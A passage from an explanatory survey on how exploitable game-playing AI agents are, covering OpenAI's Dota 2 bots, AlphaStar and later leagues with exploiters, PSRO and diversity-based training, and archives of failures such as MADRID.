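In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's main building, the Ancient. Each player controls a hero with special abilities, buys items for it, and fights alongside weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a bot for the one-on-one version of the game. The bot learned mainly by self-play, but people wrote the list of a few dozen item sets it could buy.

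In August 2017 the bot won two of three games against Pajkatt, a professional. He won the other by buying a magic wand unusually early. He lured the bot into fights it would normally have won, then used the wand and other items to heal. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played anyone with an early wand, because that purchase wasn't on the list.

OpenAI added the purchase to the list and continued self-play. Three days after Pajkatt's win, the bot beat Sumail, a top one-on-one player, 6–0. Sumail noticed that the bot cast spells from outside his field of view, which stops the opponent's wand from charging. The developers hadn't known about that rule, so the bot had apparently learned more about wands than how to avoid Pajkatt's trick. OpenAI changed other parts of the bot in those three days, so the wins don't measure the effect of this fix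 alone.

In the same week, self-play corrected a different weakness without outside help. A new version kept losing health at the start of the game, and OpenAI realised that the bot was baiting its copies into attacking too aggressively. With more self-play, it learned to counter this. The copies could use the trick on each other, so it came up in training, whereas none of them could buy an early wand.

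OpenAI then let the public play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try to beat it by any means. The successful exploits were of three kinds:

- Some players got the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as they appeared. Dozens of creeps ended up following the player around the map, and the bot eventually lost a tower.
- Others bought two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start, killed it early, and used the lead to kill it again.
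- Several strong players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

The creep trick looks most like a hole, because leading creeps around the map is odd and only helps much later. The spell attack took a lot of skill, so the bot may simply have been outplayed. OpenAI thought it could fix all three the same way as the wand problem, but it didn't report how often any of them came up in training.

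### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's next program, OpenAI Five, played five-a-side Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. The team also randomised the heroes and the items each hero bought, to prepare the program for the variety of human play. Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts controlled some of its decisions, such as the order in which it bought items.

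People beat early versions of Five several times. In one game in August 2018, the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost (OpenAI, 2018). This differed from KataGo's failures because the forecast was right and a team with bad heroes may lose however well it plays. Later that month Five lost two games to top players, though according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each. In April 2019, after eight times as much training, it beat the world champions 2–0.

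OpenAI (2019) then announced a public test called Arena, partly to find out how exploitable Five was. Over about three days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against it. Five won 7,215 (99.4%) and lost 42 to 29 different teams. But Berner and colleagues note that people abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, sometimes before play had properly begun. Of the 4,117 games that nobody abandoned, Five lost about 1%.

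Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that ten of the 42 losses were to a single team. According to the games site ONE Esports, this team won ten in a row by avoiding group fights and attacking along separate routes. Its players killed Five's creeps before they could reach the team's base, which kept in force a rule that makes buildings much harder to damage. They used invisibility, which Five handled badly, to attack buildings and escape. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and Five was slow to defend its Ancient once they reached it.

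Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group fights, so playing against copies of itself probably gave it little practice against teams that refused to fight. That would be a hole in its training curriculum, but nobody has counted how many such games it played in training.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, said that no one had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-programmed bots have. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives his claim some support, reporting that the first human win came only after 459 games and that most of the people who beat OpenAI Five were in the game's top rank. In Go, by contrast, Pelrine beat a superhuman program with a strategy that doesn't require top-level skill.

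But teams played an average of only 2.3 games each, so most had little chance to learn Five's weaknesses. A team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, so the successful team's plan probably worked much more than half the time. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off Five's learning for the event, so a longer test would have given other teams time to copy a plan that kept working.

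Another OpenAI program shows that Five's 99.4% win rate against the public is a poor guide to its exploitability. After Arena, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with about 20% of Five's compute. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of Five. If the two sides of the map are equal, the calculation used earlier for KataGo puts Five's exploitability at 0.96 or more out of a maximum of 1. Rerun learned by self-play and was probably just a better player, so its wins aren't evidence of a hole in Five's play.

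### Adding more opponents

The Capture the Flag agents trained in a population of 30, so they faced more varied opponents than Five did. By the end of a twelve-hour trial against them, two professional testers were winning only a quarter of games. This trial tests exploitability better than Arena does, because the same people played the same agents repeatedly and had time to look for weaknesses. But the testers didn't practise for as long against agents trained by plain self-play, so the result doesn't show how much the population helped.

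Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, made that comparison with trained adversaries instead of people. They trained a main agent against $n$ opponents that had the same network design and the same goal of beating it, and differed only in their random starting values. The main agent and each opponent trained for 25 million steps, so the population took $n+1$ times as many steps as the main agent alone. They then froze the main agent and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps.

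One of their two games was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Against agents trained by plain self-play, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to get ahead. Against an agent trained with 80 opponents, it needed almost twice as many, but training that agent took about 80 times as much compute.

Adversaries that kept training eventually got ahead of the population-trained agents on average, while those facing plain self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps. The self-play agents therefore looked safer by the end, but Czempin and Gleave suspect this was because training an adversary against them was less stable. Individual self-play agents also varied widely in how easy they were to beat.

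In their other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out. No adversary succeeded in the original version. The researchers then let the players send each other signals that had no effect on the game. A perfect player would ignore them, but an adversary could learn to confuse its victim when there were 50 possible signals, though not when there were fewer than 25. Training against two opponents made the victim much more robust, and training against 4, 8 or 16 did no better.

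Czempin and Gleave think the difference arises because Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. *NeuPL* (2022) found a similar limit in running-with-scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors played on a map. Larger populations were less exploitable, but going beyond eight strategies made little difference. If the number of opponents needed depends on the number of broad strategies, training a population might be feasible even in a complex game. The population would still have to include the strategy an outsider uses, and it may not if its members differ only in their random starting values.

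### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's developers gave different league members different goals. In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build a base and send out armies, and much of the map is hidden from them. There are about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step. Vinyals and colleagues explain that new strategies are hard to find by trial and error because an agent usually gets worse when it first tries one. For example, an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft badly at first, and it would need thousands of steps in the right order before switching to them improved its results.

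The league trained twelve agents at once for 44 days and regularly saved frozen copies of them, creating almost 900 players in all. Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each of the game's races (factions with different units). The final tests against people used copies of these main agents.

Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. An exploiter that was winning less than 20% of its games could practise against older, usually easier versions of the main agents, much as the Go adversary did. Once it beat all three main agents in over 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy for the main agents to train against. The exploiter then restarted from the network that imitated human players, which made it more likely that its next attack would differ. Tseng's Go adversaries, by contrast, each started from an earlier adversary and sometimes seemed to get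 stuck.

Six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat every player in the league, including old exploiters. Whenever the league saved a copy of one, there was a 25% chance that the exploiter, too, would be reset to the human-imitating network, but main agents were never reset.

Finding an attack doesn't help unless the main agent practises against it often enough. Suppose a main agent wins 95% of its games against 899 players but only 10% against one new exploiter. If it chose opponents evenly, it would meet the exploiter once in 900 games and could almost ignore it. AlphaStar instead used prioritised sampling, in which agent $A$ meets opponent $B$ with probability

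$$\frac{f(P[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_C f(P[A\text{ beats }C])},\qquad f(x)=(1-x)^p$$

The sum covers all candidate opponents, and a larger $p$ puts more weight on the hardest ones. With $p=2$, each easy opponent gets a weight of 0.05² = 0.0025 and the exploiter gets 0.9² = 0.81. The exploiter then appears in 0.81 / (899 × 0.0025 + 0.81), or about 26%, of these games. Prioritised sampling therefore deals with the problem of rare mistakes described earlier, but only for attacks that some league member has already found.

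### What each part added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this system in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. The table shows the ratings of agents trained with progressively more of the system. The last column gives relative population performance, which is the average result between two leagues when each uses its best mixture of players.

| Training | Elo rating | Relative population performance |
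|---|---|---|
| No human data | 149 | |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 | |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 | |
| Also a penalty for departing from human-like play | 1,400 | |
| Also rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 | 6% |
| Also main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Also league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The rise from 6% to 62% is weaker evidence for exploiters than it looks, because it measures whole leagues. A league that contains specialist attackers can use them against another league, so its score can rise even if its main agent is no harder to beat. The ratings measure the main agents, which gained 284 points when the league included exploiters. That gain may be slightly inflated, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar league, and agents that had trained with exploiters were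 better prepared for such opponents.

Human data made a much bigger difference, raising the rating by 1,391 points. Starting reinforcement learning from the imitating network added only 84 points to imitation alone. Most of the later improvement came from keeping agents close to human play throughout training. For example, agents earned rewards for constructing buildings and units similar to those in a selected recording of a human game. This made them practise strategies they would otherwise have dropped before learning to play them well. The test opponents included agents trained to follow human strategies, so the test may have favoured agents that had learned from human games.

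The full league showed some signs of robustness. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. New main agents consistently beat old ones, so they didn't seem to be cycling through the same strategies. They also did increasingly well against 17 hand-picked strategies from outside the league, including the cannon rush, in which a player quickly builds gun towers next to the opponent's base.

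### AlphaStar against people

The final AlphaStar played 90 games on the public ladder, 30 for each race. Its developers acknowledged that these anonymous games couldn't measure how well it would do against people who had practised against it. They had stopped an earlier round of testing after players worked out which account was AlphaStar's.

Some opponents found a weakness even without such practice. Huang, Wu and colleagues report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that the published replays show Grandmasters, players in the ladder's top league, easily beating AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They also say that AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was doing. If they are right, the improvement against the 17 test strategies was falsely reassuring. The test opponents were trained agents, and a person may carry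 out the same strategy quite differently.

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each, although it could see more of the map at once than a human player can. In January 2019, a prototype that had to move a camera like a person lost a live exhibition game to MaNa. One game by an early prototype is weak evidence about the final league, whose agents all used the camera.

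### Why did the exploiters stop winning?

AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. But exploiters can also lose because they have become worse at finding weaknesses, as seems to have happened in the less successful rounds of Tseng's Go experiment.

Huang and colleagues tested this in 2023. They rebuilt AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale and again saw the exploiters become less effective. Then they kept the original kind of exploiter and added a new kind, which followed a particular human strategy until its next reset. New exploiters assigned a strategy that the main agent already won with started from a copy of the main agent and refined details such as unit control in battle. Those assigned a strategy that the main agent carried out badly started from the human-imitating network and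 earned a reward for each correct building or unit until their first mistake.

New exploiters still matched the main agent late in training, so the old exploiters' decline was a poor sign of safety. The researchers trained five different leagues for five days with equal compute, then played their main agents against one another. The figures below are each main agent's win rate against its hardest opponent.

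| League | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 6% |
| Exploiters mostly follow randomly chosen human strategies | 12% |
| Some exploiters follow strategies chosen as described above | 21% |
| Original exploiters, but agents learn to predict the opponent's strategy | 19% |
| Both changes (ROA-Star) | 50% |

After ten days of training, ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any player from the two leagues was 44%, and the rebuilt AlphaStar's was 1%. The original AlphaStar trained for longer with far more compute, so the 1% may not apply to it. The test also didn't include a new adversary trained against the finished ROA-Star.

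Unlike AlphaStar, ROA-Star was tested in repeated play. Three professionals each played it 20 times on one map, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 10, 12 and 10 games against them. Huang and colleagues conclude that no one found a strategy that could consistently beat it.

However, ROA-Star's win rate fell as the players got to know it. It won at least three of its first five games against each player, so it won at most seven of the last 15 against each of the two who tied it 10–10. Two more players might have done better if they had learned from these games first. The results show that ROA-Star had no weakness as easy to find and exploit repeatedly as the Go ring, at least for these three players in 20 games each.

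Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, also note that exploiters find it harder to beat a main agent as training continues. Their solution uses the main agent's own forecasts. After each move that doesn't end the game, the exploiter receives

$$r-\alpha\gamma\max_a Q(s',a)$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $Q(s',a)$ is the main agent's forecast of its result if it takes action $a$ in the new situation $s'$, $\gamma$ slightly discounts later results, and $\alpha$ sets how much the forecast counts. The exploiter therefore earns more for situations that the main agent expects to lose. It learned faster than standard exploiters in games ranging from noughts and crosses to the commercial fighting game For Honor.

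This method should work well when the main agent's forecasts are roughly right. But in the ring attack, KataGo forecast a near-certain win until just before the capture. An exploiter rewarded according to those forecasts would have received less reward for building the trap than for ordinary good moves. Bairamian and colleagues warn that the forecasts can be inaccurate, and they kept $\alpha$ at or below 0.1 in the simpler games so that the actual result could still outweigh them. Even so, the method may be least useful for finding holes where a program is confidently wrong.

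### A smaller league

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found in *TStarBot-X* that AlphaStar's methods worked less well with less compute. They copied its league for one race, with exploiters and a starting network trained on human games, but their system processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In repeated runs, the main agent settled within days on one of two simple early attacks, and the whole league used few types of units.

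Each exploiter had started from the same network, trained to imitate human play. Han and colleagues instead retrained that network on separate subsets of the human games, each featuring particular units or strategies, and started some exploiters from the resulting specialists. They also kept training old exploiters that still had weaknesses, and used hand-written rules to teach the main agent basic facts about the game. With these changes, the league used a much wider range of units and strategies.

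After 57 days of training, the new agent won all 24 games against two players at Master level, one level below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. These results show that it was strong, but each player had only a few games to find a weakness. The failed copy is more informative about leagues because it shows that exploiters don't necessarily produce variety, even when they start from human play.

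### Street Fighter

A league can also have exploiters without using any human games. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared five ways of training two opposing players in the fighting game Street Fighter II. All the agents took only the screen as input. They started from a network that had learned to fight the game's built-in opponent, then trained against other learning agents.

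The researchers then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives results for agents on the left and right of the screen. The policy-space method repeatedly trains a best response against a mixture of its existing strategies and adds it to the set. The two forms of independent learning train a pair of players against each other, and in one form the two players learn at different speeds.

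| Training method | Steps, in millions (left / right) | Elo rating (left / right) | New exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learning at two speeds | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
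| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league's agents had much higher ratings than the independent learners and trained for about 14 times as many steps, but they were no harder to exploit. Averaged over the two sides, the new exploiter won 94% of games against the league's agents and 93.5% against the independent learners. Against the starting network, it won 99%. Differences of a few points mean little, since repeated runs of the same attack varied by up to about five points.

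A new exploiter could beat the league's best agents nearly every time, even though the league's own results might have led a developer to think few weaknesses remained. At one stage of training, a main agent had a high win rate against almost every opponent in the league, including its exploiters.

People could exploit the agents too. Li and colleagues found that a defensive stance with well-timed low kicks won fairly consistently. This tactic is simple enough that one might expect agents to discover it while playing each other for hundreds of millions of steps.

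These agents weren't very strong, however. The game's built-in opponent was rated higher than the best league agent on the right-hand side, so some of the exploiter's wins may reflect ordinary weakness rather than holes. The final win rate also doesn't show how long the exploiter trained for each attack. A method that made it train ten times longer would look no better in this table, although it would be a considerable improvement by Tseng's measure.

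### Exploiters or human data?

In the AlphaStar experiment, human data added almost five times as many rating points as exploiters did. That ratio doesn't fairly measure how much each helped close holes, because a rating mostly reflects general strength, and the researchers added exploiters only after human data had already made the agents strong. They didn't test a league with exploiters and no human data. The Street Fighter league comes closest to that case, and its exploiters didn't make the main agent measurably harder to beat, but it trained on a different game with far less compute.

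Han's failed copy shows that exploiters and a single human-imitating network may not be enough either. Giving the exploiters different human strategies to start from did most to restore variety. In Huang's experiment, too, the worst win rate rose from 6% to 12% when exploiters followed randomly chosen human strategies, and to 21% when the choice took account of how the main agent was doing.

Most plausibly, exploiters are good at finding weaknesses close to strategies they can already play, and human data gives them more such strategies. Exploiters do contribute, since the main agent has to face a strong version of an attack before it can learn the defence. But in StarCraft II, much of the variety that made exploiters useful came from people, so these leagues are only weak evidence that a self-generated curriculum can find its own holes.

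Human games also have gaps. The Go network that Ju and colleagues trained only on human games still misjudged large rings, which people rarely build. Starting an exploiter from human strategies would do little to help it find an attack based on such rings.

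## Does rewarding diversity reduce what an adversary can win?

The StarCraft II leagues got much of their variety from human games. Developers can also try to produce variety with a diversity method, which rewards each new agent for differing from those already in the population. They hope a more varied population will be harder for an outsider to beat with an unfamiliar strategy. Whether this works depends on what the method counts as different, because playing a game differently usually means playing it badly.

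### Policy-space response oracles

Most diversity methods for two-player games are additions to one algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a strong reply to a given opponent. PSRO works as follows:

1. Each side starts with a population of one strategy, which moves at random.
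2. Every member of one population plays every member of the other, and a table records the average results.
3. The algorithm solves this table as a small game in which a move consists of picking a member. The solution is usually a Nash equilibrium, which gives each side a mixture of its members.
4. For each side, reinforcement learning trains a new strategy against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture. The mixture stays fixed during training, so the new strategy approximates a best response to it.
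5. The new strategies join their populations, and the process repeats from step 2.

Suppose both sides start with only rock in rock-paper-scissors. The best response is paper. In the small game between rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next best response is scissors. With all three moves in the population, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No strategy beats that mix, so PSRO stops.

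Changing step 3 turns PSRO into other methods. Always responding to the newest member can make training cycle, and giving all past members equal weight is fictitious play. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), lists AlphaStar's league, which includes exploiters, among the systems that PSRO inspired.

If the game is finite and each best response is exact, PSRO eventually reaches an equilibrium, but it may first have to add every strategy in the game, as it did in rock-paper-scissors. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a response trained only against equilibrium strategies may do badly in parts of the game that those strategies never reach. They therefore give every member of the population at least a small chance of being the training opponent. This helps with members that the equilibrium leaves out, but not with situations that no member produces.

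Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the problem is hard to avoid for any rule that chooses the mixture in step 3 using only results between existing members. For any such rule and any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all $N$ strategies first. In some of these games, a different choice of mixtures would reach an equilibrium in three steps, but making that choice requires knowing how strategies outside the population would do, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

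### What a population can guarantee

To judge whether a new member helps, researchers use population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the members can achieve:

$$\mathcal{PE}(\Pi)=\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(\Pi)}\epsilon(\sigma)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the population, $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the set of all mixtures of its members, and $\epsilon(\sigma)$ is the exploitability of mixture $\sigma$ when the opponent may use any strategy in the full game.

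Suppose the population contains only rock and paper, and a player uses paper with probability $x$. Against scissors, the player averages $(1-x)-x=1-2x$ per round. Against paper, the average is $-(1-x)$. The worse of these is as good as possible when they are equal, at $x=2/3$, and the player then loses 1/3 per round to either move. The population's exploitability is therefore 1/3. (PSRO's own solution at this stage, always paper, is worse because it loses 1 per round to scissors.)

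Suppose the game has a fourth move, a dud that loses to rock, paper and scissors and draws with itself. Adding the dud to the population makes it more diverse, because no existing member plays that move. But giving the dud any weight makes a mixture worse, so the population's exploitability stays at 1/3. If scissors is added instead, the population can play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, and its exploitability falls to 0.

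A useful diversity measure should prefer scissors to the dud, or at least not reward the dud so much that training goes after it.

### Measuring difference by results

Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, compare members by their rows in the results table. They borrow a tool from physics, the determinantal point process, which selects random subsets and favours those whose items are unlike one another. The determinant measures the volume that a set of rows spans, so two members with nearly the same results add almost nothing to it. The diversity of a population is the average size of the subset that this process selects:

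$$\mathrm{Div}(\Pi)=\mathrm{Tr}\big(I-(L+I)^{-1}\big),\qquad L=MM^{\top}$$

$M$ is the results table, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. When each population in the example plays itself, the formula gives the following scores.

| Population | Least exploitable mixture | Population exploitability | Determinant-based diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock and paper | 2/3 paper, 1/3 rock | 1/3 | 1 |
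| Rock, paper and the dud | 2/3 paper, 1/3 rock | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Rock, paper and scissors | 1/3 each | 0 | 1.5 |

The measure gives the dud and scissors the same bonus. This does little harm here, because diversity methods add the bonus to the reward for winning. Scissors beats the current solution, which always plays paper, and the dud loses to it, so training would still choose scissors. But plain PSRO would also choose scissors, so the bonus doesn't help either.

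Rewarding an earlier measure of diversity could help an adversary. Balduzzi's team proposed "effective diversity", which measures how much members of the equilibrium mixture beat one another by and ignores their losses. The matching version of PSRO trains new agents to build on their strengths by practising only against opponents they can beat. Perez Nieves and colleagues describe how this fails in a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats each of the others by 2/5 of a point. An agent trained this way gains more from a full win with rock, paper or scissors than from the fourth move's 2/5, so the method stops without ever trying the fourth move. An outsider who plays it wins 2/5 per round against any mixture of the other three. Plain PSRO would find the fourth move at once, because it is the best response to an even mixture of the others.

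Xiangyu Liu and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2021, which Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*. Response diversity is the distance between a new strategy's results and the nearest results that a mixture of existing members could get:

$$\min_{\beta\ge 0,\ \mathbf 1^{\top}\beta=1}\big\|M^{\top}\beta-m\big\|$$

The vector $m$ lists the new strategy's average results against the current opponents, and $\beta$ gives the weights of the mixture. Against rock and paper, scissors scores $(-1,1)$ and the dud scores $(-1,-1)$. The scores of mixtures of rock and paper lie on the line segment from $(0,-1)$ to $(1,0)$. Scissors is 2.12 away from the nearest point on this segment, and the dud is 1 away. So this measure rewards scissors more, but it still rewards the dud for losing in a new way.

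### Measuring difference by behaviour

Liu's other measure, behavioural diversity, compares which situations come up and what the player does in them:

$$D_f\big(\rho_{(\pi',\sigma_{-i})}\,\big\|\,\rho_{(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the visitation distribution, extended to include the action taken in each situation. One distribution comes from the new strategy $\pi'$ playing the opponents' mixture $\sigma_{-i}$, and the other from the current mixture $\sigma_i$ playing the same opponents. $D_f$ is any of a family of standard measures of how much two distributions differ.

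Of the measures in this section, this one is closest to the definition of a hole, because it rewards a player for making rare situations common. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the opponent plays those situations badly. In Go, the strange positions that a strong program handles well far outnumber those it handles badly, such as the ring positions.

Yao and colleagues criticise diversity measures based on results. Two different strategies can have the same results against the opponents in the table, and a bonus for unusual results can teach an agent to lose on purpose. Their main objection is that such measures depend on which opponents are in the table, whereas exploitability is measured against whichever possible opponent does best against the agent.

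They prove the point with an extended rock-paper-scissors in which one player also has super-rock, super-paper and super-scissors. Each of these does what the ordinary move does and also beats the ordinary move of its own kind. That player's population contains scissors, super-rock and super-paper, and the opponents in the table play only rock and paper. Two candidates could join the population:

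- Super-scissors has the same results as scissors against rock and paper, so a measure based on results gives it no credit.
- An even mixture of rock and super-rock has new results, so the measure prefers it.

The mixture adds nothing to the population, because it never does better than super-rock, which is already there. Before either candidate joins, the player can guarantee an average of 0.2 per round against any opponent. Adding the mixture leaves that guarantee at 0.2, while adding super-scissors raises it to 0.33. Super-scissors' advantage shows only against scissors, which none of the opponents in the table plays. Similarly, a table of results between Go programs that never build rings can't show which of them would defend well against a ring.

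Yao's team therefore compare strategies directly. They call the set of all mixtures of a population's members its policy hull, $\mathcal H$, and train each new strategy $\pi$ to maximise

$$u(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\min_{\pi'\in\mathcal H}\ \mathbb E_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi'(s)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the new strategy's average result against the opponents' mixture $\sigma$. The second is the new strategy's distance from the most similar mixture of existing members. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much two sets of move probabilities differ, and is averaged over situations $s$ from the new strategy's own games. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this distance counts. Finding the closest mixture takes too long, so the program compares the new strategy with a sample of mixtures.

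Enlarging a population's hull cannot raise its exploitability, but it doesn't always lower it. Adding the dud to rock and paper enlarges their hull and leaves exploitability at 1/3, which contradicts the statement Yao and colleagues sometimes make that a larger hull reduces exploitability. Zhang and colleagues construct a family of games and prove that, in these games, once the population contains at least one strategy that the equilibrium uses, adding one it doesn't use doesn't lower exploitability.

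The policy hull fixes one fault of the earlier measures, since super-scissors now counts as new. But it doesn't distinguish useful novelty from useless novelty. The reward for winning still has to do that, which works when a useful strategy starts to win early in its training. A half-learned ring attack loses to KataGo, as a clumsy opening does, so neither the diversity term nor the reward for winning would favour it over the many other ways of losing.

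### Exploitability in small games

Experiments still support some diversity methods. Perez Nieves and colleagues tested their method on tens of games with strong cycles and report that its exploitability was at least as low as that of other versions of PSRO, and lower in most of the games.

Yao and colleagues compared their method with several versions of PSRO in four kinds of game:

- In AlphaStar888, each player picks one of 888 agents from the training of AlphaStar, and a table gives the result.
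- In a geometric game, each player picks a point on a plane with seven humps.
- Leduc poker has a deck of six cards.
- In Goofspiel, players bid cards from their hands to win prize cards, and can use each card only once.

Their method reached lower exploitability than competing methods in AlphaStar888, the geometric game, Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel. The AlphaStar888 result is only weak evidence about StarCraft II itself, because the opponent in AlphaStar888 can only pick one of the same 888 agents, whereas a real adversary could learn a strategy that none of them uses.

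Eight-card Goofspiel was too large to compute exploitability exactly, so the researchers played the final agents against one another. Their method won 57.8% of games against plain PSRO, 63.0% against a version that trains several best responses at once, and 64.2% against a version based on effective diversity. Plain PSRO beat the effective-diversity version in 61.3% of games, so that diversity method apparently made play worse. These win rates against particular opponents don't measure exploitability.

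Zhang's team tested Yao's method in a larger game, 13-card Goofspiel. If the prizes come in random order, there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>29</sup> ways to play the cards, compared with 1.7 million for five cards and 6.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> for eight. The team ran PSRO with and without Yao's diversity term, using four rules for choosing the mixture in step 3. The table gives the estimated population exploitability halfway through training and at the end, after 153.6 million steps. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

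| Rule for choosing the mixture | Halfway, no diversity term | Halfway, with diversity term | End, no diversity term | End, with diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Nearly an equilibrium, but every member gets some weight | 0.498 | 0.562 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| AlphaRank, which favours members that others rarely displace | 0.188 | 0.251 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
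| Equal weights | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

Halfway through training, the diversity term had made all four versions more exploitable, but by the end it had made three of them less exploitable. Only two of those gains, for equal weights and for the rule that gives every member some weight, are larger than the spread between the four repeated runs. The reversal would make sense if training spends time on novelty at first and some of that novelty proves useful later. Whether a diversity method appears to help can therefore depend on when researchers stop training.

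Global PSRO, Zhang and colleagues' new method, reached 0.046 with the same number of steps. In each round, it trains 16 candidates, each against a different mixture of the existing population. It then estimates how exploitable the population would be with each candidate added, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the attacker it trained to make that estimate. Much of the advantage disappeared when it chose among the candidates at random. Rewarding the candidates for diversity clearly helped in Leduc poker, but the effect was small or inconsistent in the other games.

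The comparison suggests that diversity is more useful for proposing new members than for deciding which ones to keep. Dissimilar candidates are more likely to include one that beats an attacker, but identifying it requires testing them against that attacker.

The 13-card figures are estimates from trained attackers, so the true exploitability may be higher. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for a result like this, meaning only that nobody found a better response with the resources they had.

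Population exploitability describes the best mixture of a population's members, so a developer gets the benefit only by deploying that mixture, for instance by drawing a member at random from it before each game. The best mixture of rock and paper loses at most 1/3 per round on average, but a developer who deploys paper alone can lose 1 per round to scissors.

### Archives of failures

Researchers can look for a wide range of situations in which one finished agent fails, instead of rewarding agents for being different. This approach comes from quality diversity, a branch of evolutionary computing that searches for many good solutions of different kinds. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution found so far in each. It repeatedly makes a small random change to a stored solution, tests the result, and stores it if its cell is empty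 or holds a worse solution.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a version for finding failures. It was used to search for failures in TiZero, one of the strongest agents for the simulated football game Google Research Football. MADRID stores starting situations, each an arrangement of the players and the ball. It sorts them into 160 cells by the ball's position on the pitch, with a separate set of cells for each of several reference agents. At each step, it alters a stored situation and estimates TiZero's regret, which is how much better the reference agent would have done there. MADRID keeps the situation with the most regret in each cell.

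The result is a map of TiZero's mistakes across the pitch, including one involving the offside rule. Because each cell keeps its own worst case, the search can't fill the archive with variations on one failure. Tseng's Go adversaries had no such constraint, and most of them found new versions of the ring.

MADRID shows that TiZero plays certain situations badly, but that alone doesn't establish a hole. The search sets the positions of the players and the ball directly, so it doesn't show that an opponent could bring about those situations from the kick-off. It also doesn't count how often TiZero met similar situations in training.

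The method also needs a reference agent that does better than the target. That could be a serious limitation in Go, where KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all misjudged rings. If the reference program makes the same mistake as the target, regret is low and there is no reason to keep the position in the archive.

### Which kind of variety helps?

Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, apply quality diversity to both sides of a game. Their algorithm evolves a varied set of strategies for one side against 50 fixed opponents, picks 50 of the results to serve as the next opponents, and then evolves the other side. They compared four ways of picking those opponents:

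- "Behaviour" favours games that look different, judged by an image model from a picture of each game.
- "Ranking" favours strategies that are hard for different opponents, so that one troubles opponents that another doesn't.
- "Pareto" favours strategies that no other strategy matches or beats against every opponent.
- "Random" picks at random.

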